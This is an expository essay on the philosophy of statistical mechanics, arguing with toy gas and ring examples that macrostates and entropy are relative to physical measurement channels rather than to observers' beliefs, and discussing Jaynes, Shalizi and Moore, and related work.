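# Macrostates and abstractions as relative to measurement channels, not to beliefs

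## Microstates, macrostates and measurement channels

Statistical mechanics explains how large-scale behaviour, such as pressure or the flow of heat, arises from the motions of enormous numbers of particles. Its standard example is a gas in a box. A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, and a full description takes six numbers for each one, three for position and three for momentum. Nobody works with that description, and an engineer who wants to know how hard the gas will push on a piston needs only its pressure, volume and temperature.

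A gas has countless properties that nobody uses, such as the average height of every thousandth molecule. Physicists and philosophers disagree about why pressure belongs in physics and that average does not. Some trace the difference to the people describing the gas, and others to the gas itself. A less familiar position traces it to the physical interactions between the gas and whatever it acts on. For example, a piston would respond to pressure even if nobody had any beliefs about gases.

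### How a measurement groups microstates

A microstate is a complete specification of a system, for example every particle's position and velocity. The set of all possible microstates is the system's phase space. A partition, or coarse-graining, divides that set into non-overlapping groups. Each group is a macrostate, usually defined by the values of a few large-scale variables. Roman Frigg and Charlotte Werndl, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Statistical Mechanics* (2023), stress that each microstate belongs to exactly one macrostate, so the pressure cannot change while every molecule keeps its position and momentum. But different microstates can belong to the same macrostate. For example, swapping two molecules of the same kind changes the microstate but not the macrostate.

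Measurement is one way to get such groups. A measurement channel is a physical interaction through which one system's state affects another's. In the simplest case it is a function f that assigns a reading to every microstate. Two microstates belong to the same group when f gives them the same reading. Every microstate has exactly one reading, so the groups cover the phase space without overlapping and therefore form a partition. In *What Is a Macrostate?*, begun in 2000, Shalizi and Moore show that, conversely, any partition defines such a function, which assigns each microstate the label of its group. Real instruments are noisy, so one microstate can produce a range of readings, but Shalizi and Moore set this aside to keep the exposition simple.

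A channel does not need a person at the other end. A spring behind a piston will do.

Suppose a toy gas has four molecules, a, b, c and d, in a box, and a microstate specifies only whether each is in the left or the right half. There are 16 microstates, and LLRR is the one with only a and b on the left. A counter gives the number of molecules on the left, which sorts the microstates into groups of 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1. An alarm rings when all four molecules are in the same half, which sorts them into a group of 2 and a group of 14. The alarm's partition is coarser than the counter's, because the count determines whether the alarm rings. A tag reader shows only which half molecule a is in, which gives two groups of 8. Neither the tag reading nor the count determines the other, so those two partitions are incomparable. The counter and the tag reader together give a finer partition than either does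 alone.

Gases show the same relations. Shalizi and Moore point out that, for an ideal gas with a constant number of molecules, pressure and volume give the same partition as temperature and entropy. Hydrodynamics has a much finer partition than thermodynamics because it tracks the density of mass and energy from place to place, while thermodynamics uses totals and averages for the whole system. Both theories have passed many tests, which counts against the view that there is a single correct partition.

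### Why entropy changes with the partition

The Boltzmann entropy of a macrostate is S = k log W, where W is the number of microstates in it (or the volume of phase space it fills, when microstates form a continuum) and k is a constant that sets the units. A system has the entropy of the macrostate that contains its microstate, so changing the partition can change the entropy even if no molecule moves. The table shows this for the microstate LLRR, with k left out and logarithms to base 2, so entropy is in bits.

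| Channel | Reading for LLRR | Microstates with that reading | Boltzmann entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | silent | 14 | 3.81 |
| Tag reader | a is on the left | 8 | 3 |
| Counter | 2 | 6 | 2.58 |
| Counter and tag reader | 2, and a is on the left | 3 | 1.58 |
| Camera that sees every molecule | LLRR | 1 | 0 |

The physicist E. T. Jaynes made the same point with a crystal of Rochelle salt. The variables are temperature, pressure and volume in one set of experiments, and temperature, a component of strain and a component of electric polarisation in another. In *Gibbs vs Boltzmann Entropies* (1965), Jaynes argued that asking for the crystal's entropy is meaningless until one specifies the variables that define its state. He later wrote in *The Gibbs Paradox* (1992) that two experimenters can therefore assign different entropies to the same microstate without either being wrong.

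In *Gibbs and Boltzmann Entropy in Classical and Quantum Mechanics*, Goldstein, Lebowitz and colleagues (2019) build their partition from several large-scale variables, each rounded to the resolution of a measurement. They admit that different physicists may choose different variables and rounding, but argue that the choice matters less as the number of particles grows. One reason to expect this is that the macrostates of a real gas, such as a litre of air, differ enormously in size. In his earlier essay *Boltzmann's Approach to Statistical Mechanics*, Sheldon Goldstein estimates that the share of phase space outside the equilibrium macrostate is around 10 to the power of −10²⁰, so shifting a boundary slightly makes no practical difference. This argument works well for changes in rounding, but it is much less clear that it works for replacing one set of variables with another, as happens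 with the Rochelle salt.

The limited precision of human instruments does not settle which variables to use. Boltzmann divided the possible positions and momenta of a single particle into small cells and counted the particles in each cell. One defense of the cells is that no instrument can resolve differences within them, but Frigg objects in *A Field Guide to Recent Work on the Foundations of Statistical Mechanics* (2008) that limits on observation do not explain why it is good to coarse-grain position and momentum and bad to coarse-grain energy. The objection seems right as far as it goes, because an instrument's resolution determines how finely to divide a variable but not which variable to divide. A measurement channel determines both, since a physical interaction responds to a particular variable with a particular precision. *A brief introduction to observational entropy* (2020) takes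 this approach in quantum mechanics, where the measured quantity determines the coarse-graining and the number of distinguishable quantum states in each group replaces phase-space volume.

### Information and prediction

Boltzmann entropy only needs a count. The other standard measure, Shannon entropy, needs probabilities as well. For a variable X it is

H[X] = −Σ Pr(x) log₂ Pr(x),

which is the smallest average number of bits that can specify the value of X. If all 16 microstates of the toy gas are equally likely, the microstate has an entropy of 4 bits. (For the toy gas the equal chances are a stipulation; where the probabilities come from in a real gas is a harder matter.)

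Conditional entropy, H[X|Y], is the average uncertainty that remains about X after someone learns Y. If Y is the counter's reading, a reading of 2 leaves six possible microstates, or 2.58 bits of uncertainty, while a reading of 4 leaves only one, and so no uncertainty. The average over all readings, weighted by their probabilities, is 1.97 bits. The 2.58 bits also appear in the table as a Boltzmann entropy, because when all the microstates in a group are equally likely, the group's Boltzmann entropy equals the uncertainty that remains after the reading.

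Mutual information is the number of bits by which learning one variable reduces uncertainty about another, on average:

I[X;Y] = H[X] − H[X|Y].

The counter gives 4 − 1.97 = 2.03 bits about the microstate, the tag reader gives 1 bit, and the alarm gives 0.54 bits.

The last definition, unlike the earlier ones, concerns change over time. A process is Markovian when, once you know its present state, knowing its earlier history does not help you predict its future. Successive flips of a fair coin are a trivial case, since the chance of heads is 1/2 whatever came before.

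Shalizi and Moore give a particle moving at constant velocity as an example of a process that fails the test. If a particle now at 10 metres was at 8 metres a second ago, it will be at 12 a second from now, but if it was at 11, it will be at 9. Position alone is not Markovian, because the previous position helps predict the next one. Recording velocity as well makes the process Markovian. A particle at 10 metres moving at +2 metres per second will be at 12 a second later, and its history adds nothing to the prediction. The two cases differ only in which variables are recorded, since the particle moves the same way in both.

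The toy gas can also produce readings that are not Markovian. Suppose that at each tick, one molecule chosen at random crosses to the other half of the box, a rule that goes back to the physicists Paul and Tatiana Ehrenfest. The counter's readings are then Markovian. From a count of 1, the next count is 0 with probability 1/4 and 2 with probability 3/4, however the gas got there. The alarm's readings are not Markovian. If the alarm is silent now but was ringing one tick ago, exactly one molecule is apart from the others, and the chance that it crosses back on the next tick and sets off the alarm is 1/4. If the alarm rang two ticks ago and has been silent since, the molecules must now be split two and two, so it cannot ring on the next tick. The chance of ringing therefore depends on earlier readings, even though the present reading is "silent" in both cases.

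This test gives one non-arbitrary sense in which some partitions are better than others. Shalizi and Moore build their account of macrostates on it, with a measurement and the dynamics together determining the groups. The tag reader's partition also passes the test, because molecule a crosses with probability 1/4 at every tick regardless of what happened earlier. That partition is incomparable with the counter's, so the test does not select a single best partition.

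### Believing, detecting and behaving

Arguments about macrostates often confuse what an observer believes about a system, what an observer can physically detect, and what the system does. An example from Goldstein and colleagues helps distinguish them. An isolated room contains a battery-powered heater, and nobody knows whether it is on. If it is on, then after ten minutes the air is hot, the battery is flat and the room has a high entropy, S₃. If it is off, the room still has its low initial entropy, S₁. For an observer who gives each possibility a 50% chance, the entropy of the resulting probability distribution is (S₁ + S₃)/2 + k log 2, which is not the correct thermodynamic entropy in either case.

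The 50% is a belief, and a phone call could change it without warming the air. Whether a thermometer on the wall would distinguish the two cases is a question about detection. The answer depends on the thermometer and the air, and is the same even if nobody ever looks. Whether the heater drains its battery is a question about behaviour. Detection can change while behaviour stays the same. If the alarm replaces the toy gas's counter, the molecules hop just as before, but earlier readings no longer predict later ones.

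People easily confuse beliefs about a gas with the channels used to measure it, because most of those beliefs come from instruments and so tend to group microstates in the same way the channels do. Jaynes observed that the same phase-space volume measures both the experimenter's ignorance of the microstate and the experimenter's degree of control over it. In ordinary laboratory work, the two interpretations give the same number, so experimenters don't have to choose between them.

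There are three views of what a macrostate or an entropy depends on. On the belief-relative view, it depends on what some observer knows or believes. On the channel-relative view, it depends on the available measurement channels, whatever anyone believes. On the intrinsic view, it depends on the system alone. Rovelli (2013), in *Relative information at the foundation of physics*, states the channel-relative view most directly. For Rovelli, thermodynamics describes the interaction between a gas and devices such as a thermometer and a spring-loaded piston, because those devices respond to only a few of the gas's variables. Goldstein and colleagues don't fit neatly under one view, since they reject belief-relative entropy outright but accept that the choice of large-scale variables partly reflects human interests.

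The choice between the answers also matters to people who study natural abstractions, which are low-dimensional summaries that many kinds of agent are expected to use because of how the world is structured. John Wentworth's 2021 essay *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* argues that designing an AI system that serves human values involves translating between its concepts and ours, because humans care about things like trees and other humans, and not directly about the states of particles. This translation would be far easier if a wide variety of minds learned roughly the same summaries, but they might not if good summaries depend on the observer.

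Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider a version of this problem in which two agents agree on every prediction about what they observe but may use different internal variables to make them. They prove conditions under which one agent's variables must be a function of the other's. Their agents have the same observables, however, while someone reading the counter and someone reading the tag have different ones.

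## The views on either side: macrostates as knowledge and macrostates as properties of the system alone

In *Information in statistical physics*, Balian asks how someone who knows only the energy and density of a liquid could predict the way it scatters light. The calculation requires a probability for every microstate, and infinitely many sets of probabilities fit the same two measurements. Jaynes built the belief-relative view around a rule for choosing one of these sets.

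### Entropy as missing information

Jaynes (1957), in *Information Theory and Statistical Mechanics*, recommended the probabilities with the greatest Shannon entropy among those that agree with the data. Jaynes called this choice "maximally noncommittal with regard to missing information", because any other would amount to claiming knowledge one does not have. According to the commentary *Jaynes and the Principle of Maximum Entropy*, Shannon entropy had a bad reputation among physicists because it had produced so few new results.

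Suppose someone knows only that the counter in the toy gas reads 1 on average. One assignment that fits gives probability 1/4 to each of the four microstates with exactly one molecule on the left. Its entropy is 2 bits, but it rules out every count except 1, which the average alone doesn't justify. Of the assignments that fit, the one with the greatest entropy, 3.25 bits, puts each molecule on the left with probability 1/4, independently of the others. It leaves every count possible.

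When the known average is the energy of a gas, the same rule gives the canonical distribution, in which a microstate's probability falls exponentially with its energy. Physicists already used this distribution, and Jaynes showed in 1965 that its entropy agrees with the entropy that experimenters calculate from heat and temperature. Earlier justifications had relied on assumptions about the dynamics. One was ergodicity, roughly the assumption that an isolated system eventually spends time in each available region of phase space in proportion to the region's size. Jaynes's derivation does without it. (Whether a rule for reasoning can supply the right physical probabilities is a separate dispute.)

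In a large system, the smallest region of phase space that contains the microstate with 99% probability has almost the same log volume per particle as the smallest region that contains it with 50% probability. Both values match the distribution's entropy per particle, so the missing information also measures the volume W in Boltzmann's formula, k log W.

Jaynes then derived the second law, that entropy cannot fall in an isolated system, with hardly any mention of ignorance. An experimenter sets a gas's pressure and volume, which leaves the microstate somewhere in a region of phase space with volume W₀. Each repetition of the experiment starts from a different microstate in that region. The gas then changes without exchanging heat, for example by expanding. The region changes shape but keeps its volume W₀, by Liouville's theorem in mechanics. If every repetition ends with the same new pressure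 and volume, the transformed region must fit inside the region compatible with those values, which has volume W′. Therefore W′ is at least W₀, and entropy cannot fall in any process that the experimenter can reproduce.

### Whether entropy belongs to the observer or the experiment

When Jaynes called entropy "anthropomorphic", he seems to have meant that it depends on which variables an experimenter decides to measure or control, not that it exists only in someone's head. His example is a Rochelle salt crystal, whose entropy varies with that choice. He later defined entropy in *The Gibbs Paradox* as the size of the class of microstates that share the chosen values, a definition that does not include the experimenter's confidence.

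The second law is also relative to the chosen variables. Someone who controls an additional variable can make the entropy calculated from the others fall, so Jaynes took the law to rule out only decreases that an experimenter could produce reliably by manipulating the chosen variables. Under this version of the law, an apparent violation is evidence that somebody has overlooked a variable. In Jaynes's thought experiment about mixing two kinds of argon, even an observer who has never heard of the crucial piston material would see the extra work. The work depends on the piston being there, and knowledge matters only because it helps people build and use the piston. Jaynes came close to saying so when he wrote that the greater knowledge in this case is due to greater capabilities of control.

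This puts Jaynes much nearer the channel-relative view than the word "anthropomorphic" suggests. Balian's position is similar. He calls probabilities "inter-subjective" because two observers in the same conditions, with the same data and the same control, should assign the same ones.

Jaynes's view still differs from the channel-relative one because he left the choice of variables to the experimenter, who may own an instrument and decide to ignore it. Grad (1961) went further, arguing that the right entropy depends on a person's interests, the phenomena under study, the available precision and the method of description. He called the belief that there is only one entropy "possibly theological in origin". On the channel-relative view, macrostates depend on which interactions are available, so they can be defined even relative to something without interests, such as a spring behind a piston.

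### The melting ice cube

Shalizi and Moore object that if entropy measures ignorance, an ice cube melts when somebody becomes sufficiently ignorant of it, which is absurd. An ice cube melts just as fast when the kitchen is empty. They also point out that increasing entropy drives many physical processes. A stretched rubber band, for instance, pulls back mainly because its long molecules have far more coiled arrangements than straight ones, and it would pull just as hard if someone knew where every atom was.

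Parker (2006), in *Thermodynamics, Reversibility and Jaynes' Approach to Statistical Mechanics*, replies that statistical mechanics is a theory of inference and does not offer what the objection requires. On this view, the motions of the molecules melt the ice, and a person with limited information uses entropy to predict what will happen. Someone with complete knowledge of the molecules would not need the statistical prediction, but the ice would melt just the same. Parker accepts that irreversible behaviour may have a physical origin, but argues that the statistical formalism will not reveal it.

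Parker sees an advantage in this modesty. If we give equal probability to all the microstates compatible with a half-melted ice cube and run the laws of motion backwards, the calculation implies that the cube was probably more melted ten minutes ago, which contradicts everyone's memory. But if the probabilities are only tools for inference, nobody has to treat them as a description of the cube's actual past.

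The reply removes the absurdity but has a serious drawback, because entropy then plays no part in explaining why ice melts. Jaynes's argument from reproducibility is a better answer. The melted state of an isolated glass of water fills a vastly larger region of phase space than the unmelted state, so no procedure limited to the usual variables could reliably return the water to the unmelted state. Those volumes are the same when the kitchen is empty. The best Jaynesian answer to the ice cube example therefore uses the part of Jaynes's account that has least to do with belief.

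### An observer who keeps measuring

Shalizi (2004), in *The Backwards Arrow of Time of the Coherently Bayesian Statistical Mechanic*, found a more technical problem. Suppose an ideal observer describes an isolated system with a probability distribution over its microstates. Shalizi makes three assumptions:

- The dynamics are invertible, so that each microstate has exactly one predecessor.
- The observer updates by Bayes's rule. This means multiplying the probability of each microstate by the chance that it would produce the new reading, and then rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1.
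- The thermodynamic entropy S is the Shannon entropy H of the observer's distribution.

Let F₀ be the initial distribution and T one step of the dynamics. Before any new reading, the observer's distribution becomes TF₀. The dynamics only move probability from one microstate to another, so

H[TF₀] = H[F₀].

(For a continuous phase space, this step needs the dynamics to preserve volume as well as being invertible. Liouville's theorem guarantees that for ordinary mechanics.)

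The observer now takes a reading M₁ of the microstate X₁ and updates to a new distribution, F₁. Some readings may increase the observer's uncertainty, but averaged over all possible readings it becomes the conditional entropy H[X₁|M₁], which can never exceed H[X₁]. The average fall is the mutual information between the microstate and the reading. Writing ⟨ ⟩ for the average over readings,

⟨S₁⟩ = H[X₁|M₁] ≤ H[X₁] = H[F₀] = S₀.

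The observer's entropy therefore never rises on average, and it falls whenever the reading carries any information. The same holds each time the step is repeated, so the arrow of time points backwards.

Shalizi adds that a noiseless reading always lowers the entropy unless it rules out no microstates. This is true when the remaining microstates are equally likely, but not in general. For example, someone who is 90% sure that the system is in one microstate may become more uncertain on learning that it isn't. The main argument depends only on the entropy falling on average.

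The toy gas illustrates the result if we replace the random hopping with a fixed rule: at each tick, molecule d crosses if exactly one of a, b and c is on the left. This rule is invertible, because applying it twice restores the original microstate. The observer starts with a count of 1, which leaves four equally likely microstates. The rule takes three of them to a count of 2 and leaves the fourth unchanged.

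| Stage | Microstates the observer has not ruled out | Observer's entropy (bits) | Boltzmann entropy of the counter's macrostate (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reading is 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Second reading is 2 (probability 3/4) | 3 | 1.58 | 2.58 |
| Second reading is 1 (probability 1/4) | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The observer's entropy falls from 2 bits to an average of 1.19, while the Boltzmann entropy rises or stays the same. Shalizi writes that in a real system, "watching a pot closely enough will keep it from boiling" unless the dynamics somehow create enough new uncertainty to cancel what the observer learns.

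One of the three assumptions has to go. Bartolotta, Carroll and colleagues (2015), in *The Bayesian Second Law of Thermodynamics*, in effect give up invertible dynamics for the system under study, by coupling it to an environment that the experimenter cannot track, so that it evolves randomly from the experimenter's point of view. They use the reading to revise the distribution at the beginning of the experiment as well as at the end. Their Bayesian second law is

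ΔH(ρₘ, ρ) + ⟨Q⟩ ≥ 0,

where ρ is the distribution without the reading, ρₘ is the distribution revised in its light, and Q is a generalised flow of heat out of the system. The quantity H(ρₘ, ρ) = −∫ρₘ log ρ is a cross entropy. It measures how much someone who believed ρ would learn, on average, from being told the exact microstate if ρₘ were the better description. This gives a second law that survives updating, but it does not rescue the isolated system. There the dynamics carry both distributions along together, so the cross entropy stays constant and nothing accounts for the rise when ice melts.

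Jaynes's own derivations drop Bayesian updating instead. After each new reading, the physicist maximises entropy again, using only the current values of the variables. In the toy gas, after a second reading of 2, the physicist would then assign equal probability to all six microstates with that count, giving an entropy of 2.58 bits. Shalizi objects that this throws away the first reading, which the physicist still remembers. Someone who updates this way will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. If the physicist maximises entropy subject to both readings, only three microstates remain, and the entropy falls as before.

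The toy gas is certain to return to a count of 1 on the next tick, because the rule undoes itself. Someone who remembers the first reading predicts this, while someone who has forgotten it gives the return a probability of 1/2. Similarly, in spin-echo experiments, a sample with no visible magnetisation later becomes strongly magnetised because of what experimenters did to it earlier. Jaynes discussed these experiments in 1965 and concluded that predictions sometimes have to take a system's past into account. Shalizi finds this inconsistent, because history seems to count only when ignoring it would give the wrong answer.

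A Jaynesian could say that real observers forget because they cannot compute the motions of 10²² molecules. Shalizi answers that this would make entropy depend on the observer's processing speed. Whether forgetting does any harm would also depend on how thoroughly the dynamics mix phase space, and Jaynes had hoped to avoid such questions.

Jaynes's 1965 paper contains a better answer, which drops the third assumption. He proved there that the entropy of a distribution is at most the experimental entropy, and equals it only for the canonical distribution. The experimental entropy counts every microstate compatible with the final values of the variables, "whether or not they could have resulted from the experiment". The correct entropy is therefore the 2.58 bits given by six microstates, while the 1.58 bits given by three microstates describe what the observer knows. Shalizi also prefers to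 drop the third assumption and use Boltzmann's definition, which here gives the same 2.58 bits.

Balian calls such a quantity the relevant entropy, meaning the information still missing when one knows only a chosen set of variables. When it rises, information has passed from those variables into others that the description ignores. In the toy gas, the information went into the position of d. All three remaining microstates have d on the left, which accounts for the 1-bit difference between 2.58 and 1.58. The counter cannot detect this, but a tag reader for d could.

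Shalizi's argument refutes the view that thermodynamic entropy is everything an ideal observer does not know. It does not refute Jaynes's experimental entropy, which is defined by a chosen set of variables. But someone who adopts that definition can no longer say that entropy is simply the observer's ignorance, because an observer can know more than the values of those variables.

### Variables that change slowly

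The intrinsic view starts from the fact that nobody picks macroscopic variables at random. Goldstein and colleagues emphasise that Boltzmann entropy belongs to an individual system in a microstate, whereas Gibbs entropy belongs to a probability distribution. Boltzmann entropy is therefore a property of the gas once its microstates have been partitioned into macrostates. A defender of the intrinsic view has to show that the partition also depends on the gas alone, and the gas's dynamics are the most promising basis for that argument.

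Conserved quantities are the clearest case. An isolated gas keeps its total energy and number of molecules indefinitely, while collisions change the velocity of any one molecule billions of times a second. Balian notes that the conserved variables are the relevant ones at equilibrium. A local average, such as the energy in a cubic millimetre of gas, is not conserved, but it can change only when energy crosses the region's surface, so it changes much more slowly than the velocities of the molecules inside. Hydrodynamics uses averages of this kind as its variables.

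Other variables are slow for different reasons. Schulman and Gaveau's *Coarse grains* quotes a passage about mixtures of reacting chemicals from a textbook by Landau and Lifshitz. The molecules' motion reaches equilibrium quickly while the reaction hardly advances, so the chemical composition serves as a macroscopic variable in the meantime.

Schulman and Gaveau turned this idea into a procedure for finding partitions. They start with a system that jumps between microstates with fixed probabilities, and count two microstates as close if the system readily gets from one to the other. One of their measures of distance is

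D²(x, y) = −log Pr(the system is at x after t steps, given that it starts at y),

with an upper limit for when the probability is close to zero. An algorithm then groups microstates so that the distances within each group are small. Nobody tells it which variables matter.

They tried the measure on a particle that moves at random around a ring of 50 sites. The distances reproduced the layout of the ring, so groups would consist of neighbouring sites, but the result depended on t. With t = 10, sites more than 10 steps apart could never share a group. With t = 100, the particle could reach any site, but near and far sites were still easy to tell apart. With t = 1000, the distances ranged only from 3.87 to 3.96, so all 50 sites could reasonably be treated as one group. In a model of a ferromagnet, the procedure also recovered magnetisation as a macroscopic variable.

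This is the best evidence for the intrinsic view, since position and magnetisation come out of the dynamics without anyone specifying them in advance. But Schulman and Gaveau say that their prescription is not unique, and that the groups, and therefore the entropy, are defined only relative to a time scale of observation. They also generally chose the number of groups themselves.

A defender could reply that the system still determines which partition goes with each time scale. That seems right, and it is a substantial fact about the system. But something outside the system has to set the time scale, and it can be a physical object rather than a person. For example, a heavy piston that takes a second to respond averages over changes that a light membrane would follow.

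Slowness also selects too many variables. When Schulman and Gaveau applied their distance measure to many diffusing particles, density did not emerge, because the measure depends on which particle is where. The toy gas with random hopping has the same problem. LLRR and RRLL have the same count, but the gas takes at least four ticks to get from one to the other, and no pair takes longer. The count is also no slower than the tag. Each tick halves the count's expected distance from 2, and the probability that a is on the left approaches 1/2 at the same rate. The dynamics alone give no reason to prefer the counter to the tag reader.

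### Several levels of description for one fluid

Shalizi and Moore object more generally that if macrostates were purely objective, physicists would have to use a single level of description, yet thermodynamics and hydrodynamics both succeed at different levels. Boltzmann's counts of the molecules in each cell are a third level, finer than hydrodynamics.

The natural reply is that the levels form one ordered family. Adding up the numbers in Boltzmann's cells over all momenta gives the density at each place, and adding up the densities gives the totals of thermodynamics. Shalizi and Moore say that physicists can sometimes prove such relations and generally believe they hold. A defender of the intrinsic view could then say that the fluid determines the whole family, and that a person only decides how much detail to keep. Slow time scales fit this reply, because groups that are separate at shorter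 time scales tend to merge at longer ones.

This reply removes any conflict between the levels, but it does not give the fluid a single entropy. Suppose an insulated gas is hot at one end and cold at the other. If it is described only by its total energy, volume and number of molecules, it is assigned the entropy of a uniform gas. If the description also includes the energy at each place, the entropy is lower. The difference matters in practice because an engine connected to both ends can extract work from the gas, while a device that responds only to the totals cannot use the temperature difference.

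The partitions also can't all be ranked from coarse to fine. The counter's reading doesn't determine the tag reader's, or the reverse, so neither partition is finer than the other. The same is probably true of Jaynes's two sets of variables for Rochelle salt. Combining all the variables into a finer partition wouldn't give the one true entropy, because, as Jaynes points out, a physical system always has more macroscopic variables than anyone observes or controls, so there will be another to add. Only the complete microstate leaves nothing out, and there the count W is 1 and the entropy is zero for both ice and water.

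## Shalizi and Moore: a measurement and the dynamics together fix the macrostates

The dynamics of a gas allow several ways of discarding detail, and nothing in the gas alone determines which one to use. Shalizi and Moore add a measurement and derive the macrostates from the measurement and the dynamics together. They posted the argument as a preprint in 2003, and *Foundations of Physics* published it more than two decades later, in volume 55.

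### From readings to causal states

The construction starts with a rule T that takes the system from one microstate to the next at each time step. T may involve chance, but Shalizi and Moore allow no hidden variables, so the microstates are Markovian. An observation function f gives a reading for every microstate. Applying f at each step produces a sequence of readings, the observed process. This process need not be Markovian, and for the toy gas's alarm it is not.

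A history of readings locates the microstate more precisely than the latest reading does. Let F(x) be the set of microstates that give the reading x, and let TF(x) be the set of microstates they reach one tick later. If the last two readings were x and then y, the present microstate must lie in

F(x, y) = F(y) ∩ TF(x).

Longer histories narrow things down further. But much of this extra detail may be useless for predicting later readings, so the next step discards it. Two histories count as equivalent when they give the same probabilities for the future:

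past ~ past′ exactly when Pr(future | past) = Pr(future | past′).

The future here means the whole sequence of later readings, because two histories can give the same prediction for the next reading but different predictions for the one after. A set of equivalent histories is called a causal state. The idea comes from computational mechanics, a theory of prediction that James Crutchfield and others have developed since 1989.

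Finally, each causal state picks out a group of microstates, those the system could be in after one of the histories in that causal state. These groups are Shalizi and Moore's macrostates. They are defined by T, f and a set of probabilities, not by anyone's opinion about the system. The probabilities also depend on how the system was prepared.

### Why causal states predict best

No summary of a history can carry more information about the future than the history itself. Shalizi and Moore call a partition of histories prescient if it reaches that limit, so that a history's group has as much mutual information with the future as the history does. They then rely on four results from computational mechanics.

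- **Causal states are prescient.** All the histories in a causal state give the same probabilities, so replacing a history with its causal state changes no prediction.
- **They are the coarsest prescient partition.** If a partition merges two histories with different predictions, anyone who knows only the group has to use an average of the two, and averaging loses information. Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the natural world*, prove a general version of this. A prescient partition can therefore split causal states but never merge them, apart from histories with a total probability of zero.
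- **They have the lowest statistical complexity of any prescient partition.** Statistical complexity is the entropy of the groups, or the number of bits about the past that someone needs in order to predict. Splitting groups never lowers it.
- **They are Markovian.** If two histories give the same predictions, they still do so after the same new reading is added to both. The next causal state therefore depends only on the present one and the next reading, and the present causal state already gives the probability of that reading.

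*World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (2026) expresses the first two results in statistical terms by calling causal states minimal sufficient statistics for prediction. Shalizi and Moore describe the third result as an application of Occam's razor. They minimise an entropy where Jaynes would maximise one, because their entropy measures the size of a predictor.

Without the measurement f, the coarsest self-predicting partition of any system would be the trivial one, which puts every microstate in a single group. The prediction that the system will stay in that group is always correct, and the partition is Markovian. Shalizi and Moore avoid this useless answer only because they require the groups to predict the readings of f.

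### Three instruments on a ring

Suppose a system moves around a ring of six positions, numbered 0 to 5, one step clockwise at each tick. It is equally likely to start at any position. Its microstate is its position.

One instrument shows only whether the position is odd or even. The readings alternate, so the latest one is enough to predict all later ones. There are two causal states, corresponding to positions {0, 2, 4} and {1, 3, 5}, and the statistical complexity is log₂ 2 = 1 bit.

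Another instrument shows only whether the system is at position 0. The reading "not at 0" covers five positions with different futures, but the history of readings distinguishes them. If the system was at 0 two ticks ago, it is at 2 now. Five readings always determine the exact position, so there are six causal states and the statistical complexity is log₂ 6 = 2.585 bits. This instrument gives less information per reading than the odd-even one (0.65 bits versus 1 bit), yet it leads to finer macrostates.

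If someone also tosses a coin at every tick, and the instrument shows the coin's face as well as odd or even, there are four possible readings. But the current face doesn't help predict later tosses, so "even, heads" and "even, tails" give the same predictions, and the four readings collapse to two causal states.

| Instrument | Possible readings | Causal states | Statistical complexity (bits) | Causal states compared with readings |
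|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd or even | 2 | 2 | 1 | identical |
| At position 0 or not | 2 | 6 | 2.585 | finer |
| Odd or even, and the coin | 4 | 2 | 1 | coarser |

Shalizi and Moore give physical examples of all three relations. An ideal gas near equilibrium resembles the ring with the odd-even instrument. Its present pressure, volume and temperature predict their later values as well as their full history would, so these readings already define the macrostates.

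A ferromagnet resembles the ring with the position-0 instrument. Its response to a magnetic field depends on earlier fields, an effect called hysteresis. An observer who records only the applied field needs its history to predict the response, but recording the magnetisation as well removes that need. Shalizi and Moore prove that such a supplementary variable always exists in principle, and usually there are many. For the position-0 instrument, the supplementary variable must distinguish positions 1 to 5 from one another, but it may group position 0 with any of them. That gives five equally economical choices, each of which supplies the missing 1.94 bits. If nobody can build an instrument to measure such a variable, the observer has to keep using histories.

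Spin glasses, which are disordered magnets with memory effects, look like a counterexample. Their responses to oscillating fields vary over sixteen orders of magnitude in frequency, and at low temperatures some would take geological ages to settle down. Shalizi and Moore propose to describe a spin glass by the probability that it occupies each of its many metastable states. The present probabilities then predict later ones without any history, which removes the memory effects. But this fits poorly with the rest of the account, because the probabilities describe a collection of samples and f was supposed to give a reading for the microstate of a single system.

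Nematic liquid crystals offer a physical counterpart to the coin. Their rod-shaped molecules tend to line up, and physicists call the direction of local alignment the director. The rods look the same when turned end to end, so "up" and "down" are the same alignment. An instrument that recorded the director as an arrow would record one or the other at random, and merging the two readings would make predictions no worse.

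Readings can also lose their predictive value if they are too far apart. If someone measures the pressure and energy of a litre of gas once a year, the molecules mix so much between readings that one reading doesn't help predict the next. Every history then leads to the same predictions, so the gas has a single causal state. To specify the measurement fully, we therefore have to give the interval between readings as well as f. Schulman and Gaveau's groups also depended on a time scale, which here is part of the measurement.

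### Whether macrostates must preserve the readings

In their abstract, Shalizi and Moore define the macrostates as the unique maximal (coarsest) partition that is consistent with the observations and Markovian. Their introduction describes this as a process in which observers keep refining the readings until the readings predict their own future values. But refining a partition always preserves its distinctions, and causal states sometimes lose distinctions that the readings make. On the ring with the coin, for example, the causal state doesn't determine which face the coin is showing.

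The optimality results apply to a partition that contains only the distinctions that matter for the future. The paper's abstract fits a second partition, which combines those distinctions with the present reading. T and f determine each partition uniquely, so Shalizi and Moore's main claim holds whichever one they choose, but the entropy depends on the choice.

In the toy gas with random hopping, one molecule crosses at every tick, so the number on the left alternates between even and odd. The alarm rings when that number is 0 or 4. If the number is even now, the alarm cannot ring on the next tick, and if it is odd, the alarm rings with probability 1/4. Nothing else about the gas affects the alarm's future, so its causal states are "even" and "odd", with eight microstates in each. This partition is incomparable with the readings, because silence occurs with both even and odd numbers, and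 an even number occurs with both silence and ringing. Shalizi and Moore list this fourth possibility but give no physical example of it. While the alarm is ringing, the gas has a Boltzmann entropy of 3 bits under the causal-state partition and 1 bit under the partition that also preserves the reading.

The step from histories back to microstates can also fail. Rosas and colleagues describe a system with three microstates, a, b and c, and an instrument that shows only whether the system is in a. To give their example simple numbers, suppose that from a or b the system moves to a, b or c with probability 1/3 each, and that from c it moves to a or stays in c with probability 1/2 each. It can never go from c to b, so the longer the instrument shows "not a", the more likely the system is to be in c. The chance that the next reading is "a" is 0.417 after one "not a" since the last "a", 0.452 after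 two and 0.471 after three. This chance keeps rising as the run gets longer, so each length of run is a different causal state.

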